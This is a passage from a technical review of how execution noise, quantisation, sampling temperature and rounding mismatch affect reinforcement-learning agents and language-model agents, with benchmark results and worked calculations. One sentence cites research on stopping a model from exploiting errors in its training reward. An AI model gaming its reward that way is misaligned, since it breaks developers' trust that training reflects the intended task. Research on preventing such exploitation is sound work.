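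The SHAPO paper explains the effect with a simple Gaussian policy. Actions far from the policy's average are rare, so the agent has little experience of them. If a rare action turns out badly, SHAPO changes the policy more than the ordinary method does, and if it turns out well, SHAPO changes it less. Under the paper's formula with a disturbance of 0.1, the change after an action three standard deviations from the average is about 30% larger for a bad result and 24% smaller for a good one.

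Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing methods and tested them on two navigation tasks with hazards and two walking robots, with five training runs each. One of the four methods could not be used on the robots. SHAPO improved return, safety or both in every task. However, they tuned only SHAPO's settings and kept those of the existing methods fixed, which gave SHAPO an extra chance to improve. They partly addressed this for one method by varying how strongly it initially penalised unsafe behaviour, and SHAPO gave a better combination of return and safety at every setting they tried.

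These experiments measure accidents and return during learning. They don't show how well the finished policy would handle a faulty motor.

### Flatness in language models

Developers often train language models on mathematics by having them write several answers to each problem, checking the answers with a program, and making the correct ones more likely. A model trained this way usually does better on its first attempt but may lose some less common correct solutions. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) tried to prevent this loss by adding SAM to training.

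The table compares GRPO, a standard training method, with and without SAM. Pass@1 is how often a single answer was correct, and Pass@256 is how often at least one of 256 answers was correct. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Pass@1, standard | Pass@1, SAM | Pass@256, standard | Pass@256, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama 1B, mathematics | 6.5 | 6.5 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
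| Qwen 3B, mathematics | 18.5 | 18.2 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, programming | 56.7 | 54.5 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

With only three training runs per method, the confidence intervals for the first two models on mathematics overlap, so those gains are uncertain. The results are clearer on programming, where SAM raised Pass@256 by 4.0 points and lowered Pass@1 by 2.2, both by more than the stated uncertainty. Kim and colleagues describe the Pass@1 results as comparable, but a user who wants a single answer would get a correct one less often. Applying SAM at every fifth update instead of every tenth also improved results with many attempts and reduced accuracy on the first.

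Computing time can't explain these differences. Training with SAM on only every tenth step took 16.87 hours, compared with 16.91 hours for standard training.

Kim and colleagues also disturbed the weights of the finished models with small random errors. This raised the training loss by an average of 0.44 for the standard model and 0.06 for the one trained with SAM, which is direct evidence that the SAM model tolerates noise in its weights, at least on the training objective. But pass@256 measures the variety of a model's answers, so a higher figure doesn't show that the model recovers better from errors.

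Other researchers use flatness in language models for different purposes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for policies whose reward stays high when the output probabilities change a little, so that later training does less damage. Ackermann and colleagues use flatness to stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward it is trained on, and report better results than the usual method of keeping the model close to its starting point. They acknowledge that their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses from a list of words.

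### Noise inside the network

The studies of human judgement suggested that noise during a computation can make a different decision rule worthwhile. Researchers have tested related ideas in artificial networks by disturbing the activity of their units. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart report that moderate noise helps networks make decisions under forms of uncertainty absent from their training.

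But a network can also come to depend on the noise. *Paradoxical Noise Preference in RNNs*, by Eckstein and Srinivasan, studied recurrent networks, whose activity at each step feeds into the next. Some worked better with noise than without it, but only when the noise entered before each unit's activation function, which turns the unit's total input into its output.

A common activation function passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's input is 0 and noise with standard deviation σ enters before the function, the function removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so the average output is about 0.4σ. The rest of the network is trained on this output. When the designer removes the noise, the output falls to 0, which is about 0.4σ below the average that later layers were trained on. Making the computation more accurate can therefore make the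 trained agent worse, as with the darts player. Noise that enters after the function averages zero, so removing it causes no such shift.

Averaging reduces positively correlated errors less than independent ones. Suppose a network averages 100 units whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the average is 0.1 if the errors are independent, but about 0.46 if each pair has a correlation of 0.2. A network trained with independent noise could therefore be poorly prepared for a temperature change that affects every unit at once. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, point out that most work on noise in artificial networks has ignored correlations.

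### Training for an inexact chip

The same reasoning applies to a network that will run on an inexact chip. Suppose the chip rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step r. The rounding errors then have a variance of about r²/12, and the curvature formula gives an expected loss of about

r²C/24.

Removing one binary digit doubles r and so quadruples the loss. A policy with a quarter of the total curvature could therefore use one fewer digit for the same loss. The models that Kim and colleagues compared differed about sevenfold in their sensitivity to random errors in the weights. If rounding acted like these random errors, the flatter model could use one or two fewer digits.

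The same weight always rounds to the same value, so a designer can simulate rounding exactly during training and let the network adapt to it. Analogue chips may differ from one another, and their errors may change over time. A network meant for many such chips needs new random errors throughout training, because it would otherwise adapt to one particular set.

Too much noise in the weights can prevent learning altogether, as it may have done in Flageat and colleagues' tests on Ant.

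### Too much noise

An agent can learn to give up even when it trains with the right kind of noise, as in Shani and colleagues' maze. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for steering through a gap 20 centimetres wide, loses 0.2 points for each attempt, and gets 0 points for staying put. If it aims for the middle of the gap, the results are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the steering error | Chance of success | Average value of an attempt |
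|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 95% | 0.75 |
| 10 cm | 68% | 0.48 |
| 30 cm | 26% | 0.06 |
| 50 cm | 16% | −0.04 |

An agent trained with errors of 50 centimetres should learn to stay put. If the errors are only 5 centimetres when the agent is used, it loses 0.75 points each time.

With errors of 30 centimetres, trying is still the better choice, but the agent needs about 200 attempts before its average result is two standard errors above zero. With errors of 5 centimetres, a single attempt is usually enough to show that trying is better. A designer who expects large errors can therefore start with small ones and increase them gradually, so that the agent finds the gap before the feedback becomes unreliable.

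### Why noise can improve noise-free scores

Several of these methods, including the adversarial training used by Tessler and colleagues, improved results even in tests without noise. The ordinary agents in those comparisons must have been below the frontier, so it was possible to improve both nominal value and robustness.

Noise can help because it smooths out small bumps in the objective that would otherwise trap the search. Suppose the return from choosing a number x is

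J(x) = −x² + 0.2 cos(20x).

The best choice is x = 0, with a return of 0.2. But the cosine term creates many small peaks, and a learner that starts at 1.5 and only moves uphill gets stuck at about 1.53, with a return of −2.2. Averaging over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 multiplies the cosine term by e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, so the small peaks practically vanish and the learner can climb almost all the way to 0. In this example, the best choice is the same with and without noise, so robustness requires no loss of noise-free return. Training with noise nevertheless appears to raise the noise-free return by 2.4.

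Noise can also make an agent explore. An agent that has found one adequate route may never try another unless something pushes it off course. The interference in training seemed to have this effect in Tessler and colleagues' experiments.

A third possibility is that noise acts as regularisation. An agent trained from a few starting positions can learn habits that work only from those positions, such as a fixed sequence of moves. Noise makes these habits less reliable in training, so the agent has to respond to what it observes. This may improve its score from new starting positions, even without noise. But if the agent will only ever face the original positions and execute its moves exactly, the memorised sequence may be the best policy, and training with noise would then lower its score.

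### How to look for a hidden price

A fair test has to give the ordinary agent as much computing time as the noise-trained one, including the time spent trying out settings, so that both have the same chance to improve.

The experimenter should also vary the noise in both training and testing. They could, for example, train agents at five noise levels, including zero, and test each agent at all five, with enough training runs to distinguish real differences from luck. If the agents trained without noise score best in the noise-free tests and those trained with noise score best in the noisy ones, optimal performance and noise tolerance conflict for that training method. If the noise-trained agents score best in every test, noise improves training, but it remains unknown how much noise-free performance, if any, an agent must give up to tolerate noise.

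An experimenter can then make two copies of the winning agent and train both further for the same amount of time, one without noise and one with it. If the copy trained without noise improves in noiseless tests but gets worse in noisy ones, the original agent's success had hidden a trade-off between performance and noise tolerance. If neither copy improves under its own training condition while getting worse under the other, any conflict between the two goals near that policy is probably small.

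Venkataraman and Seiler's experiments avoid much of this difficulty because the optimal controller is known. Their ordinary searches also ended somewhat below the optimum, but the two researchers could compare every policy with it. Nobody knows the best possible score for a walking robot or a language model, so an experimenter can report at most how much nominal value an agent gives up compared with the best policy found so far.

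## What do tests of language-model agents show?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps. At each step, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far. It then writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a command for other software such as a file system or a booking service. The program carries out the call and adds the result to what the model reads next.

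Implementation noise can enter this loop through random sampling of the model's next token (a word or piece of a word), quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits), or failed tool calls.

Most robustness tests of these agents disturb the input rather than the execution of actions. They make the user's instructions vague or contradictory, or make a tool return false information. This is observation noise, because the agent still carries out its policy faithfully on the bad input. Such tests have some bearing on execution noise, since in both cases the agent has to notice that something has gone wrong and recover. But an agent that copes with one kind of noise may fail under the other, as some of the simulated robots did.

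### Random choice of words

Operators control the randomness with a setting called temperature, T. If the model gives a token probability p, the routine draws it with a probability proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. Near T = 0, the routine almost always takes the most likely token, and above T = 1 it takes unlikely tokens more often than it would at T = 1.

Temperatures above 1 have a large effect because the model chooses from so many tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99%, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the right token's probability falls to about 3%.

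| Temperature | Chance of drawing the right token |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 1.3 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 32% |
| 2 | 3% |

Developers often train these agents on randomly sampled tokens, so sampling from the same probabilities during use is faithful execution rather than noise. Sampling at a temperature of T = 2 adds noise, because the agent then often does things that its policy makes very unlikely.

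Operators can also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens that together cover a fixed share of the probability, such as 90%. Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the most likely token's. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose raw scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score, and changing the temperature does not affect which tokens it keeps.

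Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, compared such rules on agents that fix reported problems in real software projects. The table shows the share of 50 problems solved by agents based on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, in up to 500 steps per problem.

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens removed | 46% | 0% |
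| Top-p | 46% | 0% |
| Min-p | 46% | 48% |
| Top-nσ | 52% | 52% |

In another test with 100 problems at T = 2, agents using top-p solved none, because their commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. Agents using top-nσ solved 51. The same pattern held for two larger models, and for all three models on 100 new problems.

Top-nσ mostly removes the noise, so its steady results don't show that agents tolerate random words. In tests of long-form writing, it typically kept one token per step at any temperature, which left nothing to draw at random. Top-p kept 2 at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. Min-p let in a few more tokens than top-nσ and still did no measurable harm at T = 1.5, so agents can probably tolerate some variation among plausible words. Agents failed completely when the routine could draw from almost the whole vocabulary.

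Performance collapses more abruptly on long tasks because a single malformed command can end a run. If each token has a 0.01% chance of ruining the run, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of failing. With a per-token chance of 0.001%, the agent's chance of failing falls to about 10%.

At T = 1, Roush and colleagues found no significant differences between the sampling rules for coding agents. The agents solved nine problems with top-nσ but not top-p, and six with top-p but not top-nσ, a difference of 6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 15. This is weak evidence that ordinary sampling does no harm, because a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

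The same temperature can also produce different amounts of noise in different software. Three widely used programs for running models apply the temperature first and then remove unlikely tokens. Another, llama.cpp, removes unlikely tokens first by default, so a high temperature cannot bring them back.

Between T = 0 and T = 1, the effect of temperature varies with the model. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of tool use, QwQ-32B scored 75.47% at T = 0 and 75.60% at a higher temperature. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), ministral-3's success rate on engineering tasks fell from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1, while the rates of two Gemma 4 models hardly changed.

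Randomness sometimes helps. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) describes a planner for physical tasks that generates several candidate actions and compares them. Its success rate rose from 52.6% at temperature 0 to 60.0% at temperature 1.25, but dropped sharply at temperatures of 1.75 and above. Randomness varies the candidates, and a bad candidate does no harm if the planner rejects it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents worked on a shared task. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 multiplied their odds of success by about 1.5, which would turn a 50% chance into 60%. This may be because identical agents without randomness tend to make the same move at the same time.

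### Weights with fewer digits

Quantisation can increase an agent's errors without much changing its score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compares quantised and full-precision agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The quantised agents made many more failed tool calls but scored about the same. The extra failures rarely affected the outcome because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task and the quantised agents recovered from each error as reliably as the full-precision ones.

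A limit of this kind can hide a rising failure rate until it suddenly becomes a serious problem. Suppose an agent needs 20 successful calls, repeats every call that fails, and has to stop at the eleventh failure. If 10% of calls fail, it runs out of attempts in about 0.01% of tasks. That share rises to 2.6% if 20% of calls fail, and to 27% if 30% fail. Agents with failure rates of 5% and 10% would therefore have almost the same final score, even though the second is much closer to the rate at which its score would fall sharply.

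*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests coding agents with 4-bit weights on competition programming problems, and reports that their accuracy can stay the same while their route to a solution, use of tools and typical failures change.

Measurements of the effect are also fragile. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on recovery from temporary tool failures. With Qwen2.5-7B, the 8-bit version did between 50 points worse and 35 points better, depending on the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B under one of the prompts, the result depended on the scoring:

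- The 4-bit version led by 17.5 points when each version's score covered only the tasks it could complete without faults.
- The two versions tied when both scores covered the same tasks.
- The 8-bit version led by 28.3 points when the score covered every task.
- The 4-bit version led by 15.0 points when the score covered every task and the program rejected badly formatted output.

Hu used only twenty tasks, which may explain some of the variation between prompts. But the reversals between scoring methods come from the same logs, so more tasks would not necessarily remove them.

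Very low precision does more obvious damage. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models at six levels of precision from 8 bits to 2, using Polish instructions. Performance collapsed at a similar level of precision in all three, but the models failed in different ways. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion weights typically failed after several steps and thousands of tokens, while one with 11 billion mostly invented an answer at the first step. A safeguard that stops long, unproductive runs would catch many of the first model's failures and few of the second's.

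These studies compare a model with a less precise copy of itself, so they show how much the noise changes one policy. They don't show whether another policy would have tolerated the noise better, so none of them measures how much performance an agent must give up for robustness.

### Three attempts at the same task

Repeated runs show how much an agent's results depend on chance. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed results from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks in software such as calendars, online shops and cloud systems. Twenty-two models from 2025 and earlier attempted each task three times. The table lists five of these models and the percentage of tasks each solved.

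| Model | Average run | At least one of three runs | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 43.5 | 57.4 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (reasoning) | 35.2 | 54.6 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3 | 43.5 | 22.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 18.9 | 33.0 | 5.7 |
| o3 | 18.6 | 26.8 | 10.3 |

If Claude 4.5 Opus had a 43.5% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would solve about 82% of tasks at least once in three attempts and only 8% all three times. The actual figures are much closer together, so its results depend more on the task than on luck. Grok 4 Fast and o3 have almost the same average, but o3 is much more consistent.

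Across all models and tasks, all three runs succeeded in 12.5% of cases, all three failed in 65.0%, and the results were mixed in 22.5%. Lee calls the failures in mixed cases reliability failures, because at least one successful run shows that the model can do the task.

Mixed results on the same task don't show that randomness lowers an agent's average score. Without randomness, the agent would repeat the same run every time, and that run might fail. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If the operator froze one random run per task, the agent would solve the same tasks every time, about half of them. Its results would be consistent, but its average score would be about the same.

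### Do runs fail because they stray?

Lee proposes that the results are mixed because successful runs tend to use similar tools, and an agent that happens to stray from them is more likely to fail. For each task, Lee lists the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the list. If the list has three tools, and a run uses those three and one other, the run scores 3/4.

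Lee then compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, which removes differences in ability and difficulty. In the 488 cases with both outcomes, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). The difference remained in several checks, including one that controlled for run length and one that excluded tools obviously connected to the task.

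The association is therefore fairly solid, but the causal claim is weaker. Lee argues that two runs of the same model on the same task differ only by chance. But chance affects everything in a run, not just the choice of tools. Suppose an agent misreads a number, its next calls return nothing useful, and it starts to try other tools. It strays because it is already failing, so keeping it to the usual tools wouldn't correct the number.

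Successful and failed runs did not differ significantly at 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through. At 75%, the difference was 0.015 (p = 0.043), which is weak evidence after tests at several points. By the end, it was 0.039. Lee takes this timing as a sign of gradual drift, but it fits at least as well with the difference being a symptom of failure, which would also appear late.

Part of the final difference may come from how the score works. In one of Lee's examples, the usual tools include the one that writes the output file and the one that declares the task finished, so a run that gets stuck before using them scores lower because it failed.

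Lee also found that a tool call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual after an unusual call. One deviation may lead to another, but repeated calls to the same unusual tool would also produce this pattern, and agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors.

Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could cause both the straying and the failure, and proposes an experiment to test this. An experimenter would copy a run three-quarters of the way through, steer one copy back to the usual tools, and let the other continue.

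So far, the practical benefit is only an estimate. Lee calculates that restarting the third of runs that stray most would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, assuming that the restarted runs keep to the usual tools as closely as successful runs do. The average success rate on tasks with mixed results was about 49%, so a restart without any other help would more plausibly gain 4 or 5 percentage points. An operator also can't tell in advance which tasks will give mixed results, and would waste restarts on tasks that the model never solves.

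### Failing tools and unreliable users

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, tested 24 models with noisy users and tools. The noisy users give vague, contradictory or irrelevant instructions, change the subject, or test the limits of what the agent knows. The noisy tools fail, or return incomplete, false, misleading or excessive information. A language model generates the noise. The researchers adjusted its instructions to harm the performance of one agent, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping every task solvable, and then used the same instructions for all the models.

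On average, noise lowered scores by 20.8%. The table gives the percentage of τ²-bench tasks that five of the models solved.

| Model | No noise | Noisy user | Noisy tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (reasoning) | 87 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (reasoning) | 73 | 65 | 57 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 70 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 50 | 30 |

Noisy tools did much more harm than noisy users. Outright tool failures, the type of tool noise closest to implementation noise, did the most harm and lowered the average score to 0.31. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often guess what a confused user meant but not what a failed tool would have returned.

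These failures differ slightly from real ones because the noise generator rewrites a tool's reply after the tool has run. For a search, a false error message has the same effect as a real failure. But a payment may have gone through despite the error message, and an agent that sensibly tries again would then pay twice.

The losses are probably also larger than everyday faults would cause, since the researchers designed the noise to do harm. o3 lost a smaller share of its τ²-bench score to noisy tools than any other model, even though it was the target.

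Models that score higher without noise don't always lose a smaller share of their score when noise is added. Qwen3-Max had the best score without noise but lost 36% of it to noisy tools, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before acting are usually less robust than others, because they treat noise as meaningful and reason from it. Their scores for individual models only partly support this. With noisy tools on τ²-bench, the reasoning models lost about 31% on average and the others 38%. Of the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, five lost a smaller share with reasoning. On search tasks, the reasoning models lost more, about 22% compared with 18% for the others.

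Newer models have the same weakness. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They altered one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedure, information carried over from earlier, or the description of a tool. They altered each input in three ways, by removing something, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error, which gives 12 kinds of disturbance. Each model attempted 25 professional tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark and 25 from Toolathlon, once without a disturbance and once with each kind.

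Scores fell by an average of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fell by 5.7% and 12.6%, respectively, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell by 46.6% and 23.6%. On average, the scores of the three most capable models fell less than half as much as those of the others, but the overall relation between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant.

Each task was run only once, so small differences between models mean little. How often the results of Lee's three runs differed on the same benchmark suggests that chance alone would typically move a score on 25 Toolathlon tasks by five or six points. The average drop of 6.6 points over ten models is too large to be luck, but GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of 4.3 points could be.

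These disturbances all affect what the agent reads, so they provide little evidence of how often a failed action ruins a task. They provide more evidence of whether agents notice problems. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, on 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after a disturbance although it had solved the same task without one. In 27 of these runs, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. An agent that rarely questions odd inputs may also fail to notice when one of its own commands has no effect.

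Errors that produce a visible failure may be easier to handle. Hunyuan-3-High's success rate fell by 21 points when it was given a false description of a tool, but by only 5 points when a tool was removed. However, each figure comes from 19 tests, so the drops represent four lost tasks and one.

Disturbances can also make agents use more tokens when they succeed. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, mostly because a few runs were very long. The typical successful run used about as many tokens as before.

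### A game in which moves fail

Fewer of these tests make an agent's own actions fail at random. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a grid game in which an agent collects three keys and leaves through a door. Moves fail at a base rate set for each game, between 0 and 10%, and fail more often when the agent is low on energy or partway through a long game. The agent also has a limited and sometimes false view of the grid, hazards spread, and the game occasionally moves the agent elsewhere.

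With all these difficulties active, Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of games on a 6 × 6 grid and 38% on a 10 × 10 grid. GPT-5.2 won 48% and 26%. The experiment didn't vary the failure rate on its own, so it can't show how much failed moves affected these results. A statistical model that predicted wins from nine features of the game gave the failure rate little weight for some agents, but its predictions were right only about 60% of the time. The game also reports failed moves to the agent, so the agent doesn't have to detect its own errors.

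False observations sometimes appeared to help. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro won more often with moderate noise than with none. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka compare this with Findling and Wyart's finding that moderate noise inside a network can improve its decisions. But the improvement in the game results could be due to chance, because each result comes from only five games, and an agent with a 50% chance of winning each game would win at least four of five about 19% of the time.

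### Training language-model agents with noise

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, come closest to testing for a tradeoff. Their method, NoisyAgent, trains agents with vague, inconsistent or redundant user instructions and with tools that fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant information. The user's goal stays the same, so the reward still reflects the original task. They measured the results both with and without noise.

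The agent makes 64 attempts at each training task, and at most half of them include noise. Training makes the more successful attempts more likely. It gives each attempt an advantage of

(r − μ)/σ,

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Chen and colleagues calculate these separately for attempts with and without noise. Suppose 60% of attempts succeed without noise and 20% with it. In a single, evenly mixed group, a noisy failure would have an advantage of −0.82, so training would partly punish the agent for the noise. With separate groups, this falls to −0.5, while the advantage of a noisy success rises from 1.22 to 2.

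Training begins without noise. Whenever the agent's success rate with a type of noise comes within 5 percentage points of its rate without noise, the program makes that noise more severe and adds it to more attempts.

The table compares the results for Qwen3-32B with those of GSPO, the same basic training algorithm without noise. Each figure is the average percentage of tasks solved over four runs.

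| Tasks | GSPO, noise | NoisyAgent, noise | GSPO, no noise | NoisyAgent, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 37.7 | 43.2 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| Airline | 39.0 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Telecom | 39.3 | 43.4 | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| Food delivery | 23.8 | 28.8 | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| In-store services | 17.5 | 22.0 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Travel | 7.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

NoisyAgent did better in every row, by an average of 4.7 points with noise and 1.8 without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B model also improved in all twelve comparisons. But most of the loss from noise remained. On retail tasks, noise lowered GSPO's score by 20.8 points and NoisyAgent's by 17.1.

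The gains without noise are small enough that chance could have affected them. The retail scores appear to come from 114 tasks attempted four times each, so an improvement from 58.6% to 60.3% is about eight more successes in 456 attempts. The consistency across domains makes a real gain more likely. But all six results for a model come from the same trained agent, and a second training run might have produced different results.

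Another experiment changed parts of the method, using Qwen3-8B on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Score with noise | Score without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Adding noise to every training attempt lowered the agent's score from 21.25 to 14.75 in tests without noise and from 16.00 to 13.25 in tests with noise. The agent did not become more robust, and it ended up only slightly better than an untrained one. It probably learned little because it seldom succeeded, like the simulated robots that trained against too strong an adversary. Mixing in attempts without noise prevented most of this loss. The rising difficulty added only 1.5 points in tests with noise and 0.75 in tests without.

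These results show that ordinary training had left room for improvement on both measures, but not how the best agent with noise would compare with the best one without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise acts as extra difficulty, so harder tasks without noise might raise the ordinary score just as much. Noise might also help as it seems to help simulated robots, for instance by encouraging exploration.

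The evidence is also narrow. Both models are small by current standards, and the agents trained in synthetic environments. Several of the researchers helped create AgentNoiseBench, which supplied the noisy tests, and the kinds of noise in training and testing overlap. An independent test with new kinds of faults would be more convincing. Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for failed tool calls, so the improvement could come mostly from better handling of confusing users and false information.

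The success rate doesn't measure how much text an agent writes, which can add to the cost of running it. On retail tasks with noisy tools or users, the Qwen3-8B agent trained with noise made 11.4 tool calls per task, compared with 13.7 for the GSPO agent, but its replies were almost twice as long. On tasks without noise, its replies were also about twice as long, and it wrote about 24% more tokens per task, including its reasoning before each reply. An operator would have to pay for these extra tokens even if every tool worked perfectly.

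## Can the noise be removed or corrected instead?

Training with noise adapts the policy to noisy execution. An engineer can instead keep the policy that is best under exact execution and make the execution more exact, by reducing the noise at its source, letting the agent detect and repair its errors, or repeating each decision and taking a vote. All of these methods require extra resources, so the engineer has to weigh those against the performance lost by making the policy robust to noise.

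### Rounding errors in language models

Developers usually use two programs to run a language model during reinforcement learning. An inference engine generates answers quickly, and a training engine computes how to change the weights. Both load the same weights, so with exact arithmetic they would give every token the same probability. But they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so the probabilities differ slightly. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch.

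Most developers store numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 0.003 to 1 and then adds another 0.003. Both times the sum is closer to 1 than to 1.0078, so the result stays at 1. If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. In FP16, an older 16-bit format with steps one-eighth as large, both orders give about 1.0059.

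Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trained a small language model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve 20% to 80% of the time. A sound training method should bring accuracy on such problems close to 100%. With BF16, the standard method GRPO peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16 for both training and inference, accuracy reached about 99%. FP16 made the mismatch between training and inference, measured over whole answers, about 24 times smaller and did not slow training. Using 32-bit precision for inference alone also prevented the collapse, but made inference nearly three times slower.

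FP16 gets its extra precision over BF16 by covering a smaller range of numbers. Its largest number is about 65,000, compared with about 3 × 10^38 for BF16, and very small numbers round to zero. Training programs compensate for this rounding by multiplying small quantities by a large factor and dividing by it later. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models might still exceed the range.

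Rounding does little harm to a finished policy. When Qi and colleagues ran one finished model in different formats on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 29.9% with BF16, 30.9% with FP16 and 28.4% with FP32. The loss from noise, J0(π) − Je(π), was too small to detect. The harm comes during training, where noise makes a good policy harder to find. The program uses answers from one policy to improve a slightly different one, and the mismatch can grow with each update.

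Qi and colleagues also argue that weights tuned for the training engine are not the best weights for the inference engine, which is the one users get. They point out that the most stable BF16 method reached 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for FP16. But that method also learned slowly, so less successful training may explain some of the difference.

### Correcting the updates

Other methods correct the effect of rounding on learning without changing the rounding itself. They multiply each token's contribution to an update by k = p/q, where p is the token's probability in the training engine and q is its probability in the inference engine. This gives more weight to tokens that the inference engine chooses less often than the training engine would.

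Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite this weight as

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε,

where ε is the difference between the log-odds that the two engines give the token. If the odds differ by a factor of 3, k is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1. The same disagreement therefore has much more effect on tokens that the model is unsure about.

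The weights can become very large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can switch a token to another subnetwork. Yu and colleagues found that rounding alone explains most of the differences between the engines, but that these switches make the rare extreme differences much larger. In one trained model, the average of e^ε was about 7 and the average of its square was about 9 million, so a handful of tokens could dominate an update that used the exact weights.

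Yu and colleagues therefore cap e^ε, which makes the updates steadier but slightly biased. Their method had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks on all three models they tested. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes another remedy: recording which subnetworks the inference engine used and making the training engine use the same ones.

Qi and colleagues estimate that common versions of the weighting add about 25% to the compute needed for training. These corrections also leave the finished agent running on the same inexact inference engine as before.

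### Repeatable is not the same as accurate

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the operator fixes all the random choices. *CoRun* (2026) attributes much of this variation to servers processing several users' requests together. The number of requests changes how the chip groups its additions, and therefore how it rounds. The paper cites supposedly identical runs in which the best and worst task scores differed by up to 70%.

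Engineers can prevent this with batch-invariant programs, which add numbers in the same order however busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) credits this approach to He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. It found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests had to be repeatable, the server's total output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. In *CoRun*'s tests, the approach made some matrix multiplications take up to 36 times as long. Both papers propose faster methods.

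But a program that always adds in the same order makes the same rounding error every time. Two engines can each be repeatable and still produce different results from each other, so repeatable inference doesn't by itself remove the training-inference mismatch.

Repeatability can even make errors harder to correct. Suppose rounding makes an agent choose wrongly in 1% of situations. A second attempt from the same situation may succeed if the rounding varies between attempts, but will fail in the same way if it doesn't. Repeatability is useful for finding and reproducing faults, but an agent that relies on retries may do better without it.

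### Noticing and repairing errors

With feedback, the agent checks the result of each action and tries again if something went wrong. Suppose a step fails with probability e, the check detects a failure with probability d, and the agent can retry as often as necessary. The probability that the step ends in an undetected failure is

e(1 − d)/(1 − ed).

With e = 1%, the results are as follows.

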